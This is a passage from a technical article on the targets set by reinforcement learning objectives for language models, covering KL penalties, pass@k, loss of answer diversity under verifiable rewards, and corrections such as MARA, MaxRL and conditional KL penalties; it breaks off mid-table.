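The entropy bonus adds one or two points, with a spread of about one point between random seeds, so the correction matters much more in the theory than in these results. The gap between RLHF and DPO is far larger and in the direction the guarantees suggest. The larger DPO model also ended further from the base model than the RLHF one, with a KL of 54 compared with 24.

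The criticism of RLHF depends on its assumption about preferences. If people's choices instead reflect how much better a response is than the base model would lead one to expect, the ideal distribution is proportional to π_0 exp(r/β), and the standard objective recovers it at a fixed β.

The assumption also means that a mild preference can become a near certainty just because the preferred answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose people prefer a full explanation to a bare "Yes." nine times out of ten, and there are a thousand equally good ways to word the explanation. With γ = 1, the ideal model must give each wording nine times the probability of "Yes.", so it explains 9,000 times as often as it says "Yes." The tilted distribution with β = 1 instead multiplies the base model's overall odds of explaining by nine, however many wordings there are.

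## What target do right-or-wrong rewards set, and why does variety fall?

A verifiable reward comes from a check, such as a unit test or a known answer, and is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Training on such rewards makes a model more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt, but can make it less likely to solve the problem at all in many attempts. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k sampled attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a case in which reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points and its pass@k for k from 4 to 16 by about 4.8 points, while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, below the base model's.

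Pass@1 can rise while pass@64 falls because the two measures depend on different problems. Suppose the base model solves a hard problem once in a hundred tries. With 256 attempts, it succeeds at least once 92% of the time. If training cuts the success rate to one in a thousand, pass@256 on that problem falls to 23%. Pass@1 falls by less than a percentage point, which small gains on easier problems can hide. Zhou (2026) finds in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that the losses are concentrated on problems like this, which the base model rarely solves.

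Correct answers also become more alike. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) measures variety among only the correct responses of a Qwen2.5 model, before and after training with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO, the most common algorithm for verifiable rewards, samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. After training, one variety score was lower on all six mathematics test sets, falling from 0.59 to 0.38 on grade-school problems and from 0.48 to 0.44 on olympiad problems.

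pass@k can miss this second kind of loss, since eight copies of one solution count as much as eight different solutions. Rath (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning on grade-school problems. The correct solutions were 15% less varied in wording after GRPO, even allowing for length, yet neither method was consistently ahead on pass@8 or pass@32.

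### The target for a pass-or-fail reward

Without a KL penalty, the objective is the model's pass rate. A model that always gives the same correct answer gets the maximum, and so does one that gives any mixture of correct answers. Dymetman points out that the objective doesn't determine which of these models training produces, so the outcome depends on where training starts and how it proceeds.

A KL penalty removes the tie. The tilted distribution multiplies the base model's probability by e^(1/β) for a correct answer and by 1 for a wrong one, then renormalises. If the base model passes with probability A, the target passes with probability

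μ = A e^(1/β) / (1 − A + A e^(1/β)).

In terms of odds, this is μ/(1 − μ) = e^(1/β) · A/(1 − A), so the target multiplies the odds of passing by the same factor on every prompt. Solving for β gives

β = 1 / (ln[μ/(1 − μ)] − ln[A/(1 − A)]).

| Base model's pass rate | Target's, β = 1 | Target's, β = 0.2 | Target's, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 99.3% | 99.995% |
| 10% | 23% | 94% | 99.96% |
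| 0.1% | 0.3% | 13% | 96% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 2.2% |

Dymetman suggests that developers choose μ, which has an obvious meaning, and calculate β from it. A target that passes 90% of the time needs β = 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time, and β = 0.46 if it passes half the time. Developers can estimate A by running the check on a batch of the base model's responses. But A varies from prompt to prompt, so a single β sets a different pass rate for each prompt, as each column of the table shows. A developer who wanted the same μ for every prompt would need a separate β for each one.

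As β goes to zero, μ goes to 1. The correct answers keep their relative probabilities throughout, so the target approaches the filtered model p*. For every correct answer, the ratio p*(y)/p(y) is 1/μ, which makes the forward KL easy to compute:

KL(p* || p) = −ln μ = ln(1 + e^(−1/β) (1 − A)/A).

This goes to zero with β. The reverse KL, KL(p || p*), stays infinite for every positive β, because the target still fails occasionally. A developer can therefore bring the target as close to the filtered model as desired by lowering β, but can't use reverse KL to the filtered model as the objective. (Other divergences do allow training directly on the filtered model, which a later section takes up.)

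A model that matches its target cannot have lower pass@k than the base model or less varied correct answers. The target passes at least as often as the base model on every prompt, so its pass@k, 1 − (1 − μ)^k, is at least as high for every k. Correct answers keep their relative probabilities, so they are exactly as varied under the target as under the base model. A model that shows either decline on its training problems has missed the target. On new problems, the decline may also come from a failure to generalise.

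### Why a model far from the filtered model can win

If the model can't match the target, the best it can do depends on how the objective ranks imperfect models. For two models π and π′ with pass rates μ and μ′,

J(π′) − J(π) = (μ′ − μ) − β [KL(π′ || π_0) − KL(π || π_0)].

As β approaches zero, the second term vanishes and models are ranked by pass rate. Distance from the base model only breaks ties between models with the same pass rate.

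Dymetman illustrates this with five possible answers, of which the first three are correct. The base model's probabilities are (0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25), so it passes half the time, and the filtered model is (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0). He compares four candidates. The table gives the total variation between each one and the filtered model, along with its J at three values of β:

| Candidate | Probabilities | Pass rate | Distance from filtered model | J, β = 0.1 | J, β = 0.05 | J, β = 0.01 |
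|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.931 | 0.965 | 0.993 |
| Always answer 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.770 | 0.885 | 0.977 |
| Near miss | 0.186, 0.409, 0.335, 0.028, 0.042 | 93% | 0.07 | 0.886 | 0.908 | 0.926 |
| Mostly answer 3 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 98% | 0.54 | 0.858 | 0.919 | 0.968 |

The filtered model has the highest J in all three columns. If the model in training can't represent it, the best of the remaining three at β = 0.1 is the near miss, which has almost the same mix of correct answers but fails 7% of the time. Below β = 0.064, those failures lower J more than the greater distance of "mostly answer 3" from the base model does, so that more concentrated candidate has the higher J. Below about 0.019, the best candidate is the one that always gives answer 1, the correct answer that the base model gives least often.

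For a language model, the concentrated candidates are also easier to represent. A model that always gives the same correct answer only has to learn which token comes next at each position, while one that matches the filtered model has to divide its probability among the possible next tokens according to the chance of eventual success. Dymetman concludes that when β is small, training pushes a misspecified model toward a handful of correct answers, and toward fewer as β falls. He presents this as a qualitative prediction because it depends on which distributions real networks can represent easily, which no theorem establishes.

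### A toy language model that collapses

To show the mechanism in a case small enough for exact calculation, Dymetman built a language with three tokens, 0, 1 and 2, and responses of length three. A response passes if its first and last tokens match, as 9 of the 27 possible responses do. The base model passes about 35% of the time. The model in training is a bigram model, which chooses each token by looking only at the one before it. It therefore can't remember the first token when it picks the last, so it can't represent the filtered model. Gradient ascent on J, starting from the base model and with no sampling noise, gave these results:

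| β | Entropy | Most common responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 19 responses |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model's entropy is about 2.0. At small β, the trained model's total variation distance from it was about 0.67, although the best bigram model Dymetman found had a distance of 0.37. Eight other random base models collapsed in the same way.

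Among bigram models, a high pass rate conflicts with broad coverage. The bigram model with the lowest forward KL from the filtered model passes only 39% of the time, barely more often than the base model, and few developers would choose it over a model that passes nearly every time. The collapse is therefore harder to avoid than a comparison with this model suggests.

But the conflict explains only part of the collapse. A bigram model that always passes can produce at most three of the nine passing responses, because each middle token must have a fixed first and last token. One such model always starts and ends with 0 and varies the middle token. Another produces 000, 111 and 222. With suitable proportions, either model is closer to the base model than one that always gives 000, and it passes just as often, so it has a higher J at every β. Misspecification therefore accounts for the loss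 of six responses, and the further drop from three to one occurs because training fails to find the best bigram model.

Dymetman reports a related failure without misspecification. He repeated the experiment with a model that can look at both earlier tokens, so it can approximate the filtered model to any accuracy. This model still collapsed at small β. Starting from a model already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, so the result depended on the path of training.

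The gradient shows how this can happen. Take a model with one adjustable score per response, and let r′(y) = r(y) − β ln [π_θ(y)/π_0(y)]. The derivative of J with respect to the score of y is

π_θ(y) · (r′(y) − J).

At the start of training, r′ equals r. In the five-answer example, the derivatives for the three correct answers are 0.05, 0.11 and 0.09. The scores of more common correct answers rise faster, so the correct answers' relative probabilities move away from the base model's, even though the target preserves them. The penalty eventually counteracts this, but its correction is also multiplied by π_θ(y). If an answer's probability has fallen to one in a million, its correction is scaled down by a factor of a million.

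### Equal rewards keep rare answers rare

GX-Chen and colleagues instead argue that variety is low because the target itself is concentrated. As the previous section showed, the target's log-odds between two answers are the base model's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β. If both answers are correct, that difference is zero, so an answer that is a hundred times rarer than the other under the base model is also a hundred times rarer under the target, whatever the value of β. If the rewards differ, even a small gap can greatly change the odds. With β = 0.01, a gap of 0.1 multiplies them by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A small bonus for correct formatting, added to a pass-or-fail reward, can therefore nearly eliminate correct answers that don't get the bonus.

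On this account, the tendency of reverse KL to seek modes only partly explains the loss of variety. GX-Chen and colleagues fitted two kinds of model to a distribution with more than one peak. A single bell curve settled on one peak under reverse KL and spread across the peaks under forward KL, as textbooks describe. A flexible model, with an adjustable probability for every outcome, recovered the peaks under either divergence. If the target has only one peak, a perfect fit also has only one, and switching from reverse to forward KL with the same target won't add another.

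Another experiment used reinforcement learning to train a model that could represent any distribution over 100 tokens, starting from a uniform one. When all correct tokens had the same reward, the trained model never favoured those that were rare under the base model, whatever the value of β or the direction of the KL penalty. Misspecification can't be the reason, because the model could represent any distribution. Nor can difficulty in finding the rare tokens, because they were as likely to be sampled as the others at the start.

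The paper's published abstract goes further and says that common settings, including equal verifiable rewards, cause diversity collapse by construction. This is too strong for equal rewards, because the target is only as concentrated among correct answers as the base model already was. Equal rewards explain why training doesn't make rare solutions common, but not why solutions that used to appear should disappear.

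### Remedies that change the target

GX-Chen and colleagues propose mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which raises the reward of good but rare responses. It picks an anchor z, the response with the highest base probability among those that score above a threshold, and replaces the reward of every other response above the threshold with

r(z) + β [ln π_0(z) − ln π_0(y)].

In the tilted distribution, the bonus cancels the difference in base probability, so every response above the threshold becomes equally likely. In the five-answer example at β = 0.1, the anchor is answer 2, and the rewards of the three correct answers change from 1 each to 1.08, 1 and 1.02. Their target probabilities change from 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 to one third each.

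In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-3B had to choose 1 or 2 at random and answer in a specified format. Under ordinary training, all but one run collapsed to a single number. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers about equally often and still learned the format.

The gains on realistic tasks were smaller. On open-ended chat prompts, MARA's average score from a reward model not used in training was 1.45, compared with 1.28 for the algorithm it modified. Ten MARA responses contained 4.1 distinct answers on average, compared with 3.9, a difference about the size of the standard error. MARA did not improve a measure of variety in meaning. Combining MARA with a reversed KL penalty gave a higher score, 1.60, and more distinct answers, 4.6. In two simulated drug-discovery tasks, MARA found about 4% more high-scoring molecules for the same number of evaluations, but the molecules were not clearly more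 varied in structure.

Equal probability for every correct response is also a strange goal for long text. If the check covers only the final answer to a mathematics problem, any rambling text that ends with the right number passes, and MARA's target makes it as likely as a clear proof. There are far more rambling texts than clear proofs, so a perfectly trained model would almost always ramble. MARA avoids this in practice because it can only augment responses that the model produces, and because training stops early. It suits problems with a short list of possible answers better. The correction in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* has the same problem when applied to whole responses, since its target with a pass-or-fail reward is also uniform over everything that passes. Adding a KL penalty to that correction makes the target a compromise with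 the base model, which would at least discourage implausible text.

*SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) changes the base distribution inside the penalty instead of the reward. It multiplies π_0 by a guide function q, so the target becomes proportional to q · π_0 · exp(r/β). One version of q favours tokens at points where the model is uncertain what to write next, on the theory that solution methods often diverge there. The paper reports higher pass@1 and pass@256 with three training algorithms on a Qwen2.5 mathematics model. Since q doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct, it also promotes unusual wrong answers, which the reward has to remove.

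If the base model passes once in a thousand tries, the filtered model makes every correct answer a thousand times more likely, no matter how rare it was. The target therefore doesn't suppress rare correct answers, although Lee and colleagues blame the ordinary penalty for doing so. But training may never sample those answers, and a guide that brings them up more often could then help, even though the original target isn't the problem.

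### FlowRL and DMPO

Other researchers present distribution matching itself as the remedy. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, set out to match "the full reward distribution" instead of maximising reward. Their loss for each response is the square of

ln Z + (1/|y|) ln π_θ(y) − 15 r̂(y) − (1/|y|) ln π_0(y),

where |y| is the response's length, r̂ is its reward standardised within the sampled group, and a small network learns ln Z. Without the two divisions by length, the loss would be zero for the tilted distribution with β = 1/15 and reward r̂. Zhu and colleagues also prove that the unnormalised form has the same expected gradient as reverse KL. FlowRL therefore starts from the same kind of target and the same divergence as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

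Dividing by length changes the target. The loss is now zero when

π_θ(y) = π_0(y) · exp(|y| · (15 r̂(y) − ln Z)),

so for a response of 1,000 tokens, the reward counts as much as it would with β = 1/15,000. Two equally rewarded responses of different lengths no longer keep their base odds either. Whatever makes FlowRL preserve variety, it isn't a gentler or broader target in any obvious sense.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, object that FlowRL still uses reverse KL, which they regard as the cause of the collapse. Their method, distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO), gives each response in a sampled group a target share proportional to exp(r/α), where α plays the role of β. It compares this with the model's share, which is proportional to the exponential of the response's average log-probability per token. DMPO adds the squared difference between the two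 shares as an extra term in the GRPO loss. This changes the target as well as the divergence, because the base model doesn't appear in DMPO's target. Two correct responses of equal length should therefore end up equally likely, even if one was rare to begin with.

Li, Li and colleagues match per-token averages, so their claim that a perfect fit would sample responses in proportion to exp(r/α) doesn't follow. For two 400-token responses at α = 1, a reward gap of 0.1 would become a factor of e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, in actual probability. With unequal rewards, the DMPO term has the same exponential amplification that GX-Chen and colleagues describe.

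The two papers report average accuracy on the same six mathematics test sets, in percent:

| Study and model | Before training | GRPO | FlowRL | DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0 | 32.5 | 35.6 | not tested |
| Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | 22.7 | 38.3 | 48.4 | not tested |
| Li, Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30.0 | 42.5 | 40.2 | 44.5 |

FlowRL beat GRPO by ten points in one of its own experiments but trailed it by two in the later comparison. Its results also depend heavily on implementation details. Without a correction for reusing slightly outdated samples, the 7-billion-parameter model's average fell from 35.6% to 26.7%, well below GRPO's. *GFlowRL* (2026) replaces the network that learns ln Z with an estimate from the sampled group, because the network became unstable when trained alongside very large models.

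The evidence on variety is more favourable to FlowRL. A language-model judge gave FlowRL's solutions to competition problems nearly twice the diversity score of those from PPO, the highest-scoring alternative. On programming problems, FlowRL had a pass@16 of 56.3%, compared with 52.3% for GRPO and 49.5% for the starting model. GRPO also improved on the starting model in this test, so sixteen attempts may be too few for the decline at high k to appear.

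DMPO's main test used problems such as finding a short route through many cities, where valid answers differ in quality. The reward reflected that quality instead of only marking answers right or wrong. On problems presented as images, DMPO's solutions reached 43.1% of the reference quality on average (counting invalid ones as zero), compared with 38.4% for GRPO and 38.9% for FlowRL. Li, Li and colleagues take this as a sign of better exploration. Their ablations give this explanation less support, because training on the distribution-matching term alone reached only 38.5%, almost the same as GRPO. The trained model also had lower entropy than GRPO's, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it did better by staying more varied.

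### Telling the explanations apart

If variety falls because the target is concentrated, developers should change the reward or the base distribution. If the target is broad but the model can't reach it, they should look at the divergence or the optimiser, because a still broader target may be no easier to reach.

The fall in variety among correct answers counts against the concentrated target, at least for pass-or-fail rewards, since the target predicts no fall at all. A before-and-after comparison is imperfect, because a trained model solves more problems and the additional ones may have fewer possible solutions. Rath's comparison of two trained models has less of this problem. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning aims at the filtered model, and GRPO with a small penalty has nearly the same target, so a 15% difference in variety must come mostly from how they approach it. (Fine-tuning has its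 own costs. On a hard subset of competition problems, it solved significantly fewer than the starting model, while GRPO was statistically indistinguishable from it.)

GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with random numbers is also evidence against their own explanation. Most of the collapsed runs ended up giving only 1, which the base model preferred, but others almost always gave 2. The target keeps the base model's odds between 1 and 2, so it can't explain the runs that collapsed to 2. Misspecification is also an unlikely cause, since a model with 3 billion parameters can surely learn to choose between two digits in fixed proportions. The remaining explanation is the training process, as in Dymetman's experiment with the fully flexible model. One source of such collapse is the randomness of sampling, which the next section covers.

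The training process can also explain the decline in pass@k. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight responses contains no correct one 92% of the time. Every response then has the average reward, so the group contributes nothing to the reward term of GRPO's update. Updates from other problems still change the shared parameters and can make the rare solution rarer. Zhou's remedy keeps the model close to the base model on problems where the base model's correct answers are scarce and trains as usual on the rest. Across three training runs, it improved on GRPO in both single-attempt accuracy and success over many attempts.

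*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tests the same idea by varying which problems cause updates. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained only on problems with no observed success, its pass@256 on difficult test sets rose above the base model's. When it trained on problems it could already solve, pass@256 fell, and it fell further the more often the model had solved them before training. The target for each problem doesn't depend on which others are in the training set, so the target doesn't easily explain this result. The result also weakens the common inference that reinforcement learning teaches a model nothing it couldn't already do because pass@k falls. Pass@k can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems, if it loses the ability to solve a larger number of old ones.

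None of this rules out misspecification in large models. The experiments that isolate it use three-token responses, and *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is among the papers that attribute the loss of variety to the reverse KL instead. The concentrated target remains a convincing explanation where rewards are graded, because small differences in reward then produce very large differences in target probability. For pass-or-fail rewards, a developer can test this explanation by sampling from the base model, keeping the correct responses and measuring their variety. If the trained model's correct responses to the same problems are less varied, the target did not cause the additional loss of variety.

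## What happens when the target moves with the model?

Many recipes for training reasoning models have no KL penalty, so their objective doesn't include the base model. Huang and colleagues still find a target for them, the current model conditioned on passing the check. This is a *moving target* because every update to the model also changes the target.

### The divergence from a model to its own successes

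Let ρ be the model's pass rate on a prompt. The target has the same form as the filtered model, but starts from the current model instead of the base model:

π_θ⁺(y) = π_θ(y)/ρ if y passes, and 0 otherwise.

The ratio of the target to the model is therefore 1/ρ for every response the target can produce, and the forward KL is

KL(π_θ⁺ || π_θ) = Σ π_θ⁺(y) ln(1/ρ) = −ln ρ.

Suppose the model gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong one with probability 0.6. The target is (0.75, 0.25, 0), and the divergence is −ln 0.4 = 0.92. Minimising it means maximising ln ρ, whose gradient is

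∇ln ρ = ∇ρ/ρ = (1/ρ) E_{y∼π_θ}[r(y) ∇ln π_θ(y)].

This is the ordinary policy gradient divided by the pass rate, so a prompt the model solves 1% of the time gets a weight of 100, and one it solves half the time gets a weight of 2.

The same gradient comes from treating the target as fixed for one step. If q is the target at the current parameters, then

KL(q || π_θ) = KL(q || π_θ⁺) − ln ρ,

and the first term on the right is at its minimum of zero at those parameters, so it has no gradient. A single small step of fine-tuning on the model's own accepted responses is therefore, on average, a step up ln ρ. The two methods diverge if the developer keeps the same q for longer. Once the mix of correct answers starts to drift from q, the first term becomes positive and pulls it back. With a target that moves at every step, that term is always zero.

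### MaxRL

Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, reached the same objective by asking why reinforcement learning doesn't maximise the log-probability of a correct answer, as training a classifier does. They expand the logarithm as

ln ρ = −Σₖ (1 − ρ)ᵏ/k.

Since (1 − ρ)ᵏ is the chance that k attempts all fail, the gradient of ln ρ is the gradient of pass@1, plus half the gradient of pass@2, plus a third of the gradient of pass@3, and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term, the gradient of pass@1.

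The full series would need unlimited samples, because a prompt with no successes in the batch gives no gradient. MaxRL draws N responses and averages ∇ln π_θ over the successful ones, where ordinary reinforcement learning divides the same sum by N. The average of this estimate is exactly the gradient of the first N terms. A prompt's weight is then (1 − (1 − ρ)^N)/ρ, which never exceeds N:

| Pass rate | Ordinary RL | GRPO | MaxRL, N = 16 | Limit, 1/ρ |
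|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

With 16 responses per prompt, MaxRL is closer to GRPO on hard prompts than the limiting formula suggests, and the two differ more on easy prompts. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small when nearly every response passes, so it gives a prompt solved 99% of the time ten times the weight that MaxRL does. Tajwar and colleagues conjecture that this extra weight contributes to the decline in pass@k. The finding that training on already-solved problems lowers pass@256 fits that conjecture.

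In one MaxRL experiment, a 3-million-parameter model learned to solve mazes, with a new maze every time. MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze beat RLOO with 128 attempts. RLOO is a method close to ordinary reinforcement learning. In another experiment, a 360-million-parameter model trained on grade-school mathematics for up to 50 passes over the same data. GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes, and their pass@k fell far below the starting model's. MaxRL was slower at first but overtook them after around 30 passes.

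The largest test trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics prompts. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO at pass@1 on four test sets. Its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the base model's in seven of the eight combinations of model and test set. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO.

This does not mean that MaxRL preserves variety among the correct answers to a single prompt. On any one prompt, its average gradient differs from that of ordinary reinforcement learning only in size, not direction, so its gains must come from how it weights different prompts. Consistent with this, MaxRL models produced at least one correct response to more training prompts than GRPO models did, while GRPO and RLOO drove pass rates on individual prompts toward 0 or 1.

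### Two descriptions of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL to a fixed tilted distribution, whereas without the penalty it follows the gradient of the forward KL from a target that moves with the model.

The fixed-target description is exact for any reward, but only if β is positive. The moving-target description also applies when β = 0. It is exact for the limiting MaxRL objective with a pass-or-fail reward. For ordinary reinforcement learning, it gives the right direction on each prompt but weights the prompts incorrectly.

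A fixed target is a single distribution that one can write down before training, whereas a moving target gives training a direction but no unique endpoint, because every model that always passes is its own target. Even a model that always gives the same correct answer has a forward KL of −ln 1 = 0, because the target narrows along with the model. The usual association of forward KL with broad coverage therefore doesn't hold here. Calling either distribution "the" target of reinforcement learning hides the choice of whether to keep the penalty, which is the only term that favours one mix of correct answers over another.

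This complicates Korbak and colleagues' argument that reinforcement learning degenerates when it doesn't minimise a divergence. Maximising ln ρ does minimise a divergence, yet one of its optima is a model that gives a single answer. Minimising a divergence therefore doesn't protect variety unless the target is fixed and itself varied.

A moving target has an advantage when success is partly luck. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that conditioning on success is, to first order, the best change to a model within a certain χ² divergence of the current one. This divergence is the variance of the ratio between new and old probabilities, and the limit on it depends on how much the model's choices affect success. Exact conditioning can't lower the success rate, but it may barely raise it. In Russo's example, an agent chooses with equal probability between two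 actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Conditioning on success makes it choose the better action 50.5% of the time, which raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Training towards a fixed target would stop there. Repeating the step from each new model multiplies the odds of the better action by 1.02, so after about 230 repetitions the agent chooses it 99% of the time.

### Why ideal updates preserve the mix and noisy ones don't

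Huang and colleagues define an ideal update as the distribution q that maximises

E_{y∼q}[r(y)] − β KL(π_θ || q),

where π_θ is now the current model. The solution is the formula from the reversed penalty, q(y) = β π_θ(y)/(λ − r(y)). Every response with the same reward gets the same multiplier. In the example above, an update that raises the pass rate from 40% to 60% changes (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) to (0.45, 0.15, 0.4), and the first answer is still three times as likely as the second.

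Ideal updates therefore change the model but not π_θ⁺. With pass-or-fail rewards, each ideal update multiplies the odds of passing by some factor, as a tilt does, so a series of them moves the model toward the filtered model through the same tilted distributions that lowering β produces. The fixed and moving descriptions differ only when updates are imperfect. The KL penalty then pushes the model back toward the original mix, while a moving target is defined from the new mix.

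One imperfection is sampling noise. To isolate it, Huang and colleagues study *iterative self-distillation*, in which the model repeatedly generates responses and takes a gradient step toward them without checking them. The average gradient is Σ π_θ(y) ∇ln π_θ(y) = ∇Σ π_θ(y) = 0, because probabilities sum to one. But the gradient from any one batch is usually not zero, so the step changes the model, and the changed model generates the next batch.

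A simple resampling process shows the effect. Suppose a model gives each of two equally good answers half the time. In every round, it produces four responses, and training sets its probabilities to the observed fractions. An answer missing from all four responses gets probability zero and can't come back. In the first round, the responses split evenly only 37.5% of the time. After that round, each answer's probability is still 50% on average, but the average entropy has fallen from 0.69 to 0.54 nats. The chance that two draws from the model differ shrinks by a quarter per round on average, from 50% at the start to under 3% after ten rounds.

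Huang and colleagues prove that gradient steps on a network can't raise expected entropy if, for every possible update, entropy is concave along the line between the old and new parameters. A concave curve bends downward, so random steps that average to zero lose more entropy in one direction than they gain in the other.

In the resampling example, the parameters are the probabilities themselves. Entropy is always concave in probabilities, but not always in a network's scores. For a model with two answers and one score, the log-odds between them, entropy is concave in that score only while both answers have probabilities between about 18% and 82%. Outside that range, a small step with an average of zero raises expected entropy. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that expected entropy falls at every stage of training, and Huang and colleagues assume its condition instead of showing that real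 networks meet it.

Their reversed-reward experiment is a good test of whether noise can lower entropy in practice. They gave every response a reward of −1, so training pushed the model away from whatever it produced. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base this way on grade-school mathematics prompts, entropy fell over the long run, in occasional large drops. The average gradient is still zero with this reward and the noise is as large as before, so entropy need not rise even though common responses are pushed down more often.

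The one-score model shows why the drops are large. If the two answers have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, penalising the common one moves the score by 0.1 times the step size, and penalising the rare one moves it by 0.9 times the step size in the opposite direction. Nine times out of ten the update makes the answers slightly more varied, but one time in ten it makes them much less varied.

These experiments have no real reward, so they don't show how much noise matters in reinforcement learning. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces noise without changing the average gradient, so an ablation by Huang and colleagues gives more direct evidence. Entropy fell more slowly with methods that subtract a baseline, while reward on the training set ended up similar.

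### Do common answers win even without noise?

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, by Sinha, Elango and Liu, blames the objective instead. In a model with one score per outcome, the exact gradient raises the scores of common correct answers faster than those of rare ones, as the previous section showed. Sinha and colleagues express this as

d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

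where aᵢ is the reward of outcome i minus the average reward.

If a model starts with probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 on three answers, and only the first two are correct, the ratio between the probabilities of the correct answers grows from 3 to about 8 by the time the model passes 90% of the time, and to about 24 at 99%. Ideal updates would keep it at 3. Dividing the gradient by ρ, as MaxRL does in the limit, changes the speed but not the path, so the ratio at each pass rate would be the same as without the division.

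This collapse depends on the optimisation algorithm, although Sinha and colleagues describe it as independent. The factor p comes from following the plain gradient with respect to the scores. A natural-gradient step, which measures the size of a change by its effect on the distribution, changes each score in proportion to a alone, so equally good outcomes keep their ratio. Sinha and colleagues' abstract also contains a different formula, in which the log ratio changes in proportion to the difference in reward, so equally good outcomes wouldn't separate. The drift also weakens as training succeeds, because a approaches zero when nearly every response is correct.

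In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) ran a toy experiment that helps to separate this drift from noise. They used GRPO for 300 steps to train a model with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. When the correct outputs started with unequal probabilities, the one with the highest starting probability came to dominate in all five runs, even if its initial lead was small. When they started equal, one still came to dominate in every run, but which one varied. Without noise, equal outputs would have stayed equal, so noise must have broken the tie. The drift could then have amplified whichever output got ahead.

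### Measuring and preserving the mix

Total entropy is a poor measure of lost variety. Huang and colleagues split it into three parts,

H(π_θ) = h(ρ) + ρ H(π_θ⁺) + (1 − ρ) H(π_θ⁻),

where π_θ⁻ is the model conditioned on failing, and h(ρ) is the entropy of whether it passes, at most 0.69. In their runs, the entropy of incorrect responses was usually several times that of correct ones. Suppose the two are 200 and 50, and the pass rate rises from 20% to 80%. Total entropy then falls from about 170 to 80 even if both conditional distributions stay exactly the same. Entropy curves from two runs are therefore hard to compare unless the models are about equally accurate.

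Given this split, training can penalise only the change in the mix of correct responses. The *conditional KL penalty* is β KL(π_θ⁺ || π_0⁺), where π_0⁺ is the filtered model. It is estimated by computing ln[π_θ(y)/π_0(y)] for each correct response in a group and subtracting the average over those responses. If two correct responses have log ratios of 2 and 1, the first loses 0.5β of reward and the second gains 0.5β. An ordinary penalty would penalise both for becoming more likely than under the base model, even though training is meant to make correct responses more likely. The conditional penalty is zero for incorrect responses and for groups with fewer than two correct responses.

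The objective ρ − β KL(π_θ⁺ || π_0⁺) is highest when the model always passes and has the base model's mix of correct answers. Its optimum is therefore the filtered model for every positive β, whereas the optimum under an ordinary KL penalty only approaches the filtered model as β goes to zero. The conditional penalty in effect replaces a moving target with a fixed one. Because it leaves out failures, it is also finite for a model that sometimes fails, unlike the reverse KL to the filtered model. However, the filtered model is no easier for a network to represent, and updates that help on one prompt can still disturb the mix of correct answers on another.

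Huang and colleagues tested the conditional penalty by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO on MATH, a set of competition problems. A strong ordinary penalty severely limited the gain in reward. Over 20 passes through the data, a conditional penalty with strength 1 preserved the distribution of correct responses about as well as an ordinary penalty with strength 0.3, and it gave consistently higher accuracy.

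They then measured pass@k on MATH500, which resembles the training data, and on two much harder sets, Apex Shortlist and Apex 2025. The model trained with no penalty did best on MATH500 but collapsed on Apex 2025. The conditional penalty beat an ordinary penalty of similar strength on all three sets. The experiments used only one small model. The theory covers only the training prompts, so it doesn't explain why preserving the mix on MATH should help with Apex problems.

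### Choosing a different mix

Other corrections target a mix that the base model never had. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the probability of its outcome, which they call *inverse probability scaling*. Lochab and colleagues add a penalty of τ KL(u || π_θ⁺), where u is uniform over the correct responses.

| Method | Optimum with a pass-or-fail reward |
|---|---|
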